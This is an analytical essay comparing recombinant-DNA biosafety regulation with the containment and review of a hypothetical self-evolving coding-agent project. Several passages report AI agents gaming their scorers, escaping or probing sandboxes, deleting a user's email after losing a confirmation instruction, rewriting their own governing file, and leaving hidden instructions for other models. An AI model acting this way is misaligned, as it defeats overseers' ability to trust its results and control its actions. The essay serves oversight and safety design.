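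The test project would also create new agents from its successful ones. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children yet has a weight of 0.5 when the system picks the next parent. If the agent gains access to the scorer and raises its apparent score to 90%, its weight rises to 0.98, making it about twice as likely to become a parent. Its descendants inherit the trick, and the agent stays in the archive even if they do badly. A run like this may therefore amount to a search for weaknesses in its own sandbox, even if no single agent set out to find one.

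Removing what an agent could gain by breaching containment would help more than strengthening the barrier. The team could keep the scorer on a separate machine that returns only one number, and could discard any agent whose score the team cannot reproduce from scratch. Neither measure requires predicting what the agents will become.

### Testing the barrier before the run

NIH could certify a weakened strain before anyone put a worrying gene into it. Researchers gave the strain a harmless genetic marker, measured how often the marker survived, and sent the data to the advisory committee. Fredrickson also wanted NIH to pay for independent confirmation. The marker results were informative about later experiments because most inserted genes would make little difference to the host. Regulators have kept checking, and a commission of German biosafety experts reassessed whether strains derived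 from K12 still qualified as a safety measure after a change in the law (ZKBS, 2021).

The survival calculation also assumed that each bacterium survived or died independently of the others. If each of 1,000 cells has a one in 100 million chance of surviving, those chances can be added together. Suppose that each agent in the test project had a one in 100,000 chance of getting out, and that the run produced 5,000 agents. If the agents were independent, the chance of at least one escape would be about 5%. But agents inherit code from their parents, and the agents in the Hugging Face case passed information to each other. A single discovery could spread to a large part of the population, raising the chance of failure in a way that testing one agent could not reveal.

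A team can hire people to attack the sandbox, or set the first agent to attack it, and should probably do both. Failed attacks would show that the sandbox resists those people and that agent, but they would be much weaker evidence that it will hold the agents of generation 3,000. People testing bacteria could use a harmless marker in place of a dangerous gene, but the only good substitute for an agent more capable than any yet made would be an equally capable agent. The team could repeat the test every hundred generations with the best agent so far, but it would then be giving its strongest agents practice at escaping, and would have to keep whatever they learned out of the archive.

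Some checks do not depend on the agents. An engineer can confirm that the machine has no connection it should not have, that no passwords for outside services are stored on it, and that the addresses in a practice exercise do not belong to real organisations. These checks are equivalent to testing the air pressure in a P3 laboratory. The early history of recombinant DNA suggests that the inventors of a technique may not know such checks are necessary. The microbiologist Norton Zinder, whom Peterson quotes, recalled in 1975 that most of the pioneers had trained as biochemists or molecular biologists and did not know the usual procedures for avoiding infection. Anthropic's misconfigured tests look like ordinary failures of this kind. A committee could require someone from outside the team to inspect the set-up before the first generation runs.

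## Starting strict and relaxing on evidence

Inspecting a laboratory or a sandbox before work begins can show that a barrier is sound, but not whether the rules require more protection than the work needs. The scientists at Asilomar expected to learn this during the work. They wanted protection to be greatest at the beginning and to change as methods improved and assessments of the risk changed.

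The NIH Guidelines of 1976 were strict enough, but they included no procedure for revision. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH advisory committee, suggests in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this omission may have been a bigger problem in the first two years than the strictness, because anyone who proposed a revision could seem to be proposing a violation.

Strict initial rules can also keep researchers from gathering the evidence that would justify relaxing them. Fredrickson complains that the Asilomar rules limited experiments so severely that they "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to identify the risks. NIH dealt with this partly by asking experts what they already knew about the bacterium and partly by funding experiments to measure the danger.

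### The Falmouth workshop

In June 1977, experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risks of putting foreign DNA into *E. coli* K12, the laboratory strain that most researchers used. Talbot's 1983 insider account, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that they agreed that K12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

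This was a claim about the host, and it covered genes that nobody had studied. Talbot's description of the technique helps explain why experts were so confident. The foreign DNA is usually one gene or less, while the bacterium has thousands of its own. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to reach the right part of the body, establish itself there, survive the body's defences and spread to another person. A strain that is poor at most of these things is unlikely to become good at all of them by gaining one gene.

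Researchers had also long been exposed to the host, *E. coli* K12. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the strain to a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. He recalls that advanced laboratories used to harvest *E. coli* in centrifuges surrounded by a mist of the bacteria, so many biologists must have breathed it in.

The consensus did not cover everything people had worried about. A bacterium that cannot start an epidemic might still harm the person who swallows it, for example by making a hormone on its way through the gut. Scientists held separate meetings on viruses and plant diseases before NIH revised its rules.

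### How NIH loosened the rules

NIH finished revising its guidelines 18 months after the Falmouth meeting. It published one draft in September 1977 and another in July 1978, which it mailed to more than 2,500 people. A document accompanying the second draft explained each proposed change and why NIH had rejected some alternatives. The final version, in December 1978, lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted those that NIH considered least hazardous.

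It also supplied the missing procedure. Anyone could propose a change, and NIH would publish the proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee voted on it in an open meeting. A federal official then decided and published the decision. Talbot reports that NIH changed the guidelines about every three months from then on. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, lists the main steps.

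| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment in general, the first exemptions and a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for some K12 experiments. Many scientists using K12 now had to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower physical containment for work with other hosts, and less paperwork |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K12 and a few other hosts |
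| April 1982 | A revised set of guidelines, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

Johnson estimated that about 80% of studies used K12 as the host. That gives a rough idea of how much research the 1981 exemption could reach, but it isn't the share that NIH exempted, because the exemption had exceptions and also applied to other hosts. A later version of the rules, in NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions Under Section III-F-6*, allows an experiment to be exempted if it presents no significant risk to health or the environment. The NIH director decides this with the committee's advice, after an opportunity for public comment.

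NIH gradually relaxed the 10-litre limit, which began at Asilomar. The 1978 guidelines allowed certain experiments above 10 litres if the NIH director approved them first. Companies voluntarily submitted proposals to make human insulin, growth hormone and interferon on a large scale, and NIH approved them after the committee studied them. In April 1980, NIH issued containment recommendations for large-scale work in general. By the time of NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994), most large-scale experiments needed only a local committee's approval.

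NIH relaxed some rules more slowly than others. In 1994 a scientist still needed its permission to clone the gene for a very potent toxin. Twenty years of experience with bacteria provided little evidence about putting recombinant DNA into human patients, and some of those experiments had to go before the full advisory committee, especially if they were new in kind or their risk was uncertain.

Some scientists wanted to go much further. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped write the Asilomar statement, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group rejected the proposal. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative from the group's chairman, Susan Gottesman, which kept the rules mandatory for institutions that took NIH money. Walters thinks the episode, from Asilomar onwards, set research back by two or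 three years at most.

### The polyoma experiments

NIH also wanted to test directly whether bacteria carrying dangerous DNA could pass on the danger. Its virologists chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in rodents, and asked whether *E. coli* carrying the virus's DNA could infect an animal or give it cancer. Polyoma was convenient because the researchers knew what harm to look for and could compare the result with the harm the virus itself caused.

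Chan, Israel, Garon, Rowe and Martin reported in *Science* in 1979 that mice did not become infected after eating bacteria carrying polyoma viral DNA. In a companion paper, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), the NIH researchers measured what the viral DNA could do without the bacteria.

When they injected the DNA into mice, it was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the intact virus at causing infection, though it could still infect them at an average dose of between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, stayed free of infection. But about 10% of the newborn hamsters to which Israel and colleagues gave viral DNA developed tumours.

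The comparison with the virus matters because a test in which no animal falls ill only sets an upper limit on the risk. If none of 60 animals becomes infected, the true rate could still be around 5%, since a 5% rate would produce that result about one time in twenty. Showing directly that the rate is below one in 100 million, the limit NIH had set for the survival of DNA in weakened strains, would take some 300 million animals. Researchers avoid this by giving each animal a huge dose and working out how much weaker the material is than something familiar, in this case a virus that laboratories already handled.

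These experiments could not show that recombinant DNA was safe in general. They tested for a known danger from one virus in rodents, whereas the worry about shotgun experiments was that a fragment might do something nobody had thought to look for. *Interrupting the early region of polyoma virus DNA enhances tumorigenicity* (1979) also reports that some altered forms of the viral DNA were markedly more likely than the intact DNA to cause tumours in hamsters, so a committee would have been wrong to treat the complete set of viral genes as an upper limit on the danger of its parts.

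Judging by the published record, the first large relaxation, in December 1978, rested on expert judgment about K12, and much of the experimental work came later. The polyoma papers appeared in 1979, and NIH proposed a formal programme of risk assessment only in April of that year.

### Wright's criticism

Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, has argued that politics shaped both the choice of experiments and the interpretation of their results. Her book *Molecular Politics* treats the regulation of genetic engineering as part of a contest among scientists, corporations and other interested groups. Her evidence about polyoma includes the transcript of a 1976 NIH meeting, which she found in an archive at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A sympathetic and rather angry column in Grist summarises her findings.

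The virologists at the meeting discussed which bacteria to use. A worst-case test would have used bacteria that survived well in the animals. One participant admitted that known pathogens made more scientific sense but would send them in the wrong direction politically. Another said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology", and added that both had to count because so much science was at stake. The group chose a weakened strain. According to the column, some animals still developed tumours, yet NIH told a press conference in 1979 that this kind of research was perfectly safe.

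The virologists' use of a weakened strain was a fair test of whether the rules provided enough protection, because the guidelines required scientists to use weakened bacteria for many of the more worrying experiments. But the 1981 exemption covered K12 in general, including strains that nobody had weakened further. The polyoma results could support that exemption only when combined with the Falmouth experts' view of ordinary K12.

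The column overstates its case when it says that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. The papers on tumours in hamsters came out in 1979 in the *Journal of Virology* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Those papers deal with viral DNA alone, so they don't establish what happened to every animal that received bacteria, but they do show that NIH's researchers published unwelcome findings about the same virus. Still, none of the experiments came close to supporting the claim "perfectly safe".

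The strongest reply to worries about the outcome is the later safety record. By 1983, Talbot wrote, researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without anyone demonstrating an actual hazard. In 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, published a report on Asilomar by Katja Grace. According to its summary, the dangers that prompted the conference were effectively nonexistent, and experts disagree about whether scientists should have known this at the time.

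That record supports the decision to relax, but it doesn't show that the polyoma experiments tested the worst case. Wright's evidence is a good reason to put less weight on those experiments and more on the other evidence about K12, which seems to have been enough to justify relaxing.

### From tested cases to untested ones

Even a perfectly chosen set of experiments would have covered only a tiny fraction of the genes that biologists might put into K12, so NIH needed further premises to justify a general exemption.

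The tested cases had to resemble the untested ones. Polyoma, a tumour virus, was a sensible choice for testing because it was more dangerous than most of the DNA researchers wanted to clone. If bacteria could not easily pass on polyoma, they would probably do little harm carrying a gene for frog muscle. The resemblance was weaker for a gene whose product might cause a different kind of harm, which may be why potent toxins kept their own rules.

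Results with one foreign gene could apply to the next only if the host mattered more than the insert. K12 was important because every experiment with it shared thousands of bacterial genes and differed in about one, so a finding that K12 could not establish itself in people would apply whatever the foreign gene was. The exemption therefore named particular hosts, and a scientist who switched to a different bacterium could not rely on it.

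The hazard also had to stay the same over time. A bacterial culture can mutate, but biologists can return to a frozen stock. The K12 that NIH exempted in 1981 was, for practical purposes, the same K12 that the Falmouth experts judged harmless in 1977, so four more years of experiments with it added to the evidence about the same organism.

All three premises were reasonable for K12, and even there they needed checking. For the test project, they are much harder to defend.

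### A clean record in the test project

Suppose the team plans to produce 5,000 agents. After the first 1,000, none has left the sandbox or done anything alarming, and the team asks the committee for permission to replace the sealed computer with an ordinary sandbox that has an internet connection.

Even if we generously assume that each agent is an independent draw from the same population, 1,000 agents without an escape are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an escape rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the remaining 4,000 agents would produce about 12 escapes. The record may also be clean because the computer was sealed, in which case it provides little evidence about a sandbox with a connection.

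The assumptions are also wrong, because the later agents do not come from the same population. The run exists to produce agents unlike the earlier ones. Sheth and colleagues express the difficulty as a condition on the same observer who appears in the definition of open-endedness. M(t) is again what the observer has learned by time t, and h(A) is the harm done by artifact A. The observer's estimate of the risk is the average harm to expect given that knowledge:

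R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M(t)]

An artifact is acceptably safe if R_t(A) ≤ ε, where ε is a threshold chosen in advance. Certification fails if there are times t < t′ < t* such that

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε.

An earlier artifact can pass the threshold when a later one does not. Suppose an escape counts as 100 units of harm, anything else counts as zero, and the threshold is 1. After agent 1,000, the committee estimates that agent 1,100 has a 0.5% chance of escaping and agent 3,000 a 2% chance, so their estimated risks are 0.5 and 2. The committee can approve work up to agent 1,100, but it would be wrong to treat that as approval for agent 3,000.

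Both estimates in the condition use what the observer knows at time t, so a committee that asked about agent 3,000 at that time would have caught the problem. The condition does not cover a worse case, in which the committee wrongly puts agent 3,000 below the threshold too. Open-endedness gives some reason to fear this error, because an observer who stops learning will find later artifacts ever harder to predict.

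Surprising artifacts are not necessarily harmful, though. Sheth and colleagues make a similar point when they apply the same idea to alignment with human values, saying that the failure does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. The condition describes how a certificate can go out of date, but a committee needs other evidence to judge whether this one will.

Some of that evidence comes from systems much less open-ended than the test project. Sheth and colleagues cite reports about OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. One user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the history and dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's email. In another case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and nobody noticed the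 drift for two weeks. Good behaviour on the first day would have been weak evidence of how the agent would behave by the end of that period.

### Evidence that could still generalise

The agents in the test project do have a shared host, because the language model inside them stays fixed. If a committee could show that no program wrapped around that model would make it dangerous, it would have something close to the Falmouth conclusion about K12. The Darwin Gödel Machine suggests this would be hard to show. Its scores rose so far with the same model inside that rewriting the program can evidently change a good deal of what a model can do, whereas inserting a gene hardly ever changes what K12 can do to a person.

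A committee could still look for an upper limit on how dangerous such agents could be. It could ask skilled people, with plenty of time and money, to build the most dangerous agent they can around the model and have it attack a copy of the sandbox. If the agent came nowhere near getting out, the result would be informative about many agents that nobody had built yet. A near escape would be much less informative, since evolution might supply what the agent lacked. Wright's criticism applies with some force to this test, because a team that wants a reassuring answer can easily choose a weak attacker.

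Evidence about a single agent can also stay valid if the agent stops changing. The team could take agent 800 out of the run, freeze its code and study it for as long as the committee liked. The committee could then loosen the rules for agent 800 without loosening them for the run, much as NIH set a lower grade for bacteria with known, harmless inserts. The agent would have to stay frozen afterwards, so its users could not let it rewrite itself.

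For the run as a whole, the most useful record might be the committee's own predictions. Before each block of 100 agents, the committee would write down what it expected the agents to be able to do and how they would do it. It could approve longer blocks or relax some of the monitoring if its predictions kept proving accurate, and return to shorter blocks if they began to fail. This would give the committee evidence about its own foresight as well as the agents' behaviour. It would not protect against a sudden jump in the middle of a block, so the strongest barriers would have to stay in place throughout.

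So a clean record could justify some looser rules, mostly for agents already studied, but it is a poor reason to loosen containment for agents that do not exist yet.

### Relaxing for reasons other than evidence

AI developers have borrowed the biologists' graded levels too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, with a series of AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on biosafety levels. The company planned to move in the opposite direction from NIH, starting with modest precautions and tightening them as tests showed that its models were becoming more dangerous. It also pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

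Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026), the company's page on the policy, describes the new version as a comprehensive rewrite built on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that under the new terms the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

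The argument for this exception is that a company that pledges to pause alone gives up a great deal and may make the public very little safer. If its rivals carry on, the dangerous models may arrive at about the same time anyway, made by companies that take less care. The developer that stopped would also have less influence over how the others behave.

Transformer, a publication about AI, titled its February 2026 report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The obvious objection is that the exception applies when companies are closely matched, which is when they are most tempted to cut corners and a pledge would be most useful. Each company can also cite the others as its reason for continuing. If all of them adopted the same exception, none might ever be obliged to stop, however dangerous their models became.

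The argument about rivals could be true, but it isn't evidence about whether the models are safer than before. The Falmouth consensus, whatever its weaknesses, was about the hazard. If Wright is correct, other interests also influenced NIH, but NIH published its reasons for each major change in 1978, and outsiders could compare them with the evidence. A committee overseeing the test project could insist on the same practice. If the team asked for looser containment because a rival laboratory was catching up, the committee might agree, but it should record that the agents were as dangerous as before and that it had chosen to accept more risk.

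## Lists of dangerous agents and dangerous outcomes

A committee can tighten or relax its rules only for projects it receives. American biosecurity officials have used two kinds of list to identify these projects. A list of materials names organisms and toxins, and anyone who works with one of them has to report it. A list of outcomes names possible results of an experiment, such as a germ that resists a vaccine, whatever organism the scientist starts with. Scientists can tell whether the first kind of list covers their work by reading the label on a tube, but for the second kind they have to predict their results, which brings back some of the difficulty that containment was supposed to avoid.

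### Seven experiments and fifteen agents

The NIH Guidelines of 1976 graded experiments mostly by their materials (the donor, host and vector). The best-known list of outcomes is in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the National Research Council committee that wrote it. The committee proposed advance review for seven "experiments of concern": those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, make a microbe more harmful, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or make it usable as a weapon.

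Scientists would state on an existing biosafety form whether their project fell into one of these classes. Local committees would review the project first and pass difficult cases to NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA. Fink's committee knew its list was incomplete. The list covered only microbes and their products and left out scenarios that seemed improbable, and the committee expected that others would have to add to it over time.

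The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) combined a list of outcomes with a list of materials. It required review only for projects that involved one of 15 agents and toxins, including the causes of anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox, and that were likely enough to have one of seven effects. Federal officials condensed the committee's seven classes into five of these effects and added two more: making a population more susceptible to an agent, and bringing back an extinct agent.

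Requiring both conditions kept the workload small but exempted some experiments with outcomes on the list. The mousepox experiment had helped to persuade Fink's committee, but mousepox is not one of the 15 agents. A scientist who repeated the experiment with federal money in 2013 would not have needed a review, even though it matched a listed outcome.

Invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 projects are dangerous. The list of materials flags 300 projects, including 12 of the dangerous ones. Scientists using the list of outcomes flag 200, including 15 of the dangerous ones, and 50 projects are in both groups. The results below assume that the two lists miss dangerous projects independently of each other.

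| Rule for sending a project to review | Projects to review | Dangerous projects found |
|---|---|---|
| Listed material | 300 | 12 of 20 |
| Listed outcome | 200 | 15 of 20 |
| Both (the 2012 rule) | 50 | 9 of 20 |
| Either | 450 | 18 of 20 |

Reviewers who require both conditions waste little time but see at most half of the dangerous projects. If they accept either condition, they find nearly all of those projects but have nine times as much to read.

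In 2013, the government asked the public whether to widen the policy's scope before extending it to universities and other institutions. Of 18 comments, 11 favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014). One commenter suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any research that matched the seven effects. The office kept the list in the final policy of September 2014 because many institutions had never carried out such reviews, but promised to reconsider later.

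### From named agents to any harmful agent

Ten years later, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) widened the scope and divided research into two categories. Category 1 worked like the 2012 policy but listed nine outcomes and many more materials, over 80 according to the University of Georgia's *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential*. Category 2 defined materials by what they could do. It covered any pathogen that could probably spread uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill, and any pathogen that an experiment might turn into one. Work that began with a harmless virus could therefore fall into Category 2, so even deciding whether a material was covered now required predicting what the experiment might produce. Officials acknowledged that no set of guidelines could anticipate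 every situation.

The July 2026 policy has no list of agents. The U.S. government calls this a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one, and *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) also describes an approach centred on the potential consequences of research. The policy still lists outcomes, and its seven entries are close to those of 2012. One change is that the entry on extinct agents, which used to apply only to the 15 agents then listed, now applies to any extinct agent.

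| Policy or proposal | Materials | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | Any microbe or its products | Seven |
| DURC policies, 2012 and 2014 | 15 named agents and toxins | Seven |
| 2024 policy, Category 1 | Over 80 agents and toxins | Nine |
| 2024 policy, Category 2 | Any pathogen with pandemic potential, or that could acquire it | Four |
| July 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent | Seven |

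The 2026 text's definition of a biological agent excludes very little. It covers any microbe that can harm a living thing or spoil food, so bread mould would qualify. Reviewers therefore have to narrow the range of research by asking whether it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", meaning serious damage to something like public health, farming, the economy or the environment. Answering that question requires judgment that reviewers would not need to check a virus's name against a list.

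### The synthesis of horsepox virus

In March 2017 the American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals announced that it was developing a smallpox vaccine based on a horsepox strain that scientists had considered extinct for decades. Virologists at the University of Alberta had recreated the virus for the company, using the genetic sequence of a sample taken from a Mongolian horse in 1976. They published their work in January 2018. Koblentz (2018) argues in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* that the case for the vaccine was weak both scientifically and commercially.

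DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) point out in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis* that horsepox is not a significant disease in people. The worry was about its relative, smallpox, which vaccination had wiped out. Noyce and Evans, two of the virologists who synthesized horsepox, accept in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that they had done dual-use research of concern, because any method that can produce horsepox could also produce the smallpox virus.

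So the work met the general definition of DURC, but the policy then in force would not have covered it. Horsepox was not among the 15 agents, and the entry on extinct agents applied only to those 15. (The American rules did not bind the virologists anyway, because they worked in Canada with a company's money.) The longer lists of 2024 would not have covered the work either. None of the nine outcomes in Category 1 is the return of an extinct virus, and Category 2 included extinct viruses only if they could cause a pandemic. Fink's committee had included the synthesis of smallpox virus among its examples, so local reviewers using its list might have noticed the connection, but only if they had considered viruses other than the one named on the form.

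Under the July 2026 policy, horsepox clearly matches the entry on extinct agents. Reviewers would then ask about consequences for society. If they considered only the virus, they might let the project through, since an escape would do people little harm. But the definition of those consequences can also cover information hazards, or harm that comes from knowledge, and reviewers who took this seriously would have good reason to consider smallpox. They would also have to weigh the possible benefit of a vaccine.

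The experiment was dangerous because others could apply what it demonstrated to a different virus. Both kinds of list are poorly suited to this danger because the people who wrote them were thinking mostly of organisms. After the publication, the US government and companies that make DNA to order began considering how to strengthen the screening of customers' orders, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* recounts. They were looking for a control that would still work when the knowledge was public.

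### Mirror organisms

Mirror organisms are a harder test, because nobody has made one. The footnote in the July 2026 policy puts them under the entry for enhancing the harmful consequences of an agent, where they fit poorly. The first six outcomes all describe a change to an existing agent, such as making it more stable, or to its hosts, such as making them more susceptible, so reviewers can compare the result with the original. A mirror bacterium built from scratch would not be an enhanced version of anything, and without the footnote, a scientist could reasonably have argued that the entry did not apply.

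Officials could add the footnote only because biologists had described the danger of mirror organisms in December 2024, about 19 months earlier. So a list can include things that don't exist yet, as long as someone has already thought of them. Listing them early also disrupts little research. No laboratory had a mirror organism to give up, whereas a ban on influenza work would have stopped hundreds of projects.

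The footnote covers the creation of mirror organisms but does not mention mirror molecules. This limit seems sensible, since mirror molecules could make drugs that last longer and provoke less of an immune reaction, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). But chemists could get steadily closer to a mirror cell by making useful molecules that are each permitted, so reviewers who wait for a proposal to create the organism itself may examine only the last step.

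### Objective lists and judgments about consequences

The main argument for objective lists is that people can follow them. Two scientists at different universities who work with the same listed virus both know that their projects need review. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules should leave little room for local, subjective decisions and ensure that reviewers treat similar cases the same way. It criticizes US officials for asking people to apply vague standards to subjects outside their expertise. Clear rules would also save the time scientists spend arguing about which rules apply.

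Bloomfield and colleagues' own proposal shows how hard such rules are to write. They want to control access to new data about pathogens, because AI models trained on the data might help someone design a more dangerous virus. They sort biological data into five levels. Level 0 covers most biological data and carries no restrictions, while level 4 covers data about what makes viruses with pandemic potential spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity. But the proposal defines levels 1 to 4 as data "reasonably anticipated" to let a model learn certain things, the same phrase they criticise in the DURC policies.

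Their answer is a national board of experts that would turn the levels into categories anyone could check, such as the family of virus, the traits an experiment measures and the amount of data it collects. This would still require judgment, but the experts would make it once for everybody instead of leaving each scientist to make it alone, which would improve consistency.

The more serious difficulty is that lists use checkable features to identify danger, and those features can stop being reliable indicators. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model learns abilities closely related to the information in its training data, and that measurements of how viruses behave are especially dangerous. They acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If such models become powerful enough, data on the lower levels could become as dangerous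 as data on the higher ones, and the board would have to reclassify the data. Horsepox exposed the same problem, because the name of a virus stopped being a good guide to the danger once people could use work on one virus to make another.

People who prefer to judge research by its consequences can argue that a scientist who notices a serious danger should not be able to ignore it just because the virus is not on a list. But reasonable people disagree about consequences. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 at which 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed that year's policy. Participants found its wording ambiguous and its key terms unclear. One wanted better guidance so that two institutions would not interpret the same rules differently, and another said that the people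 responsible "literally don't know how to apply this".

That policy still included a long list of agents. The July 2026 policy has no such list, so the complaint probably applies to it more strongly. Worked examples in the agencies' guidance would help, but reviewers who rely heavily on them would be using a list again.

A sensible compromise would be to use a short list of materials as a minimum. Work with any listed material would go to review automatically, and scientists would also have to report other work that seemed likely to produce a listed outcome. This is the "either" rule in the invented example, so it would need many more reviewers than the 2012 rule. It would still depend on scientists to recognise when work with unlisted materials should be reported.

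### Capability thresholds for AI models

AI developers have listed dangerous outcomes for their own models in the form of capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards, however the model acquired the ability. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI set two levels, High and Critical, for dangers that include cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

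OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026). On 7 August, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Only a small group of testers would get access to its full hacking abilities, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026).

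Thresholds have a clear advantage over the biological lists because OpenAI can test a finished model on hacking tasks, while a virologist filling in a form has to predict the result. The disadvantage is that a dangerous model already exists by the time it is tested. A threshold of this kind is mainly a rule about what to do with a product, although OpenAI's pause in August shows that a developer can act on the possibility of danger before it is sure.

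Developers also draw the lines in different places. Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5 against a threshold for helping people make novel chemical or biological weapons. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, even though without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model can give a capable group a lot of help without making a novel weapon possible, but a reader who knew only that Mythos 5 was below the threshold might think it much safer than Anthropic did. Chan and colleagues find that developers and policymakers still have no clear, consistently applied boundaries for the abilities that create the greatest biological risk.

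### Proposals for an AI version of DURC

In an early proposal, *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) suggested a counterpart in language models for each of the seven DURC categories of biological outcome. For the harmful consequences of an agent, the counterparts were persuasive disinformation, faked images and stronger cyberattacks. For a new or revived pathogen, the counterpart was emergent abilities that lead to new types of harm.

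Some of the translations are strained. Changing the host range of a virus means changing which species can catch it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis translated this as the low cost of language models, which increases the number of people who can misuse them rather than the range of victims. A bigger problem is their conclusion that research on generative AI in general should count as DURC. The biological lists are useful because they cover only a small part of biology. Labeling a whole field raises awareness, which was one of Grinbaum and Adomaitis's aims, but it doesn't help a committee decide which of 100 projects to read first.

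Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledged other limits. DURC rules work mainly through government grants, which large AI developers do not depend on. Language models also lack a specific purpose, so their benefits are hard to state. They worried most about misuses that nobody had foreseen, which a table of seven known categories could not include.

*Dual-Use Capabilities of Concern of Biological AI Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) is a later and much narrower proposal, which concentrates on abilities that could help someone cause a pandemic in humans, animals or plants. One example, as Bloomfield and colleagues summarise it, is the ability to predict or generate variants of a pandemic pathogen that spread more easily. This resembles an entry in the Fink report, but applies to a model instead of an experiment. Experts can test a model for this ability, and most biological models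 will never come close to having it.

The narrower list works only if someone checks models before their developers give them away. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5% of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Anyone could already copy those tools, so classifying them as dangerous came too late to control who had them.

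### What an outcome list would catch in the test project

The test project would probably pass a check against a list of materials, since it starts with an ordinary coding agent. Reviewers could look at the language model inside the agent, and they would have good reason to object if its developer rated it Critical. A low rating would be less informative. Chan and colleagues note that the program around a model can add to the model's abilities, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

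A list of outcomes would be more useful. The committee could name four: an agent that can break into well-defended systems without help, one that copies itself outside the sandbox, one that tampers with the scoring or the log, and one that gives hidden instructions to people or other models.

| Possible artifact | Would the list catch it? |
|---|---|
| An agent that exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems | Yes, if the team tests for the ability |
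| An agent that deletes the marks its checker relies on | Yes, as tampering, even though nobody predicted the trick |
| An agent that leaves instructions in its log for the model that reads it | Yes, though a list written in 2018 would probably have had no such entry |
| An agent whose repairs pass every test but make software less secure | No, unless someone adds an entry, and it would be hard to detect |
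| A better procedure for proposing changes | No, because it does no harm itself and the team wants it |
| Agents that are harmless alone and dangerous together | Not if the team checks them one at a time |
| A harm of a kind nobody has described | No |

Broad headings help the list catch unknown instances of known kinds of harm, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine variant that cheated its checker. But the list misses every artifact A for which the answer to all four questions is no and the harm done, h(A) in the notation of Sheth and colleagues, is large. The committee could instead ask only "Is h(A) large?", which in principle would miss nothing, but nobody knows how to test for that. The phrase about negative societal consequences in the July 2026 policy has much the same problem.

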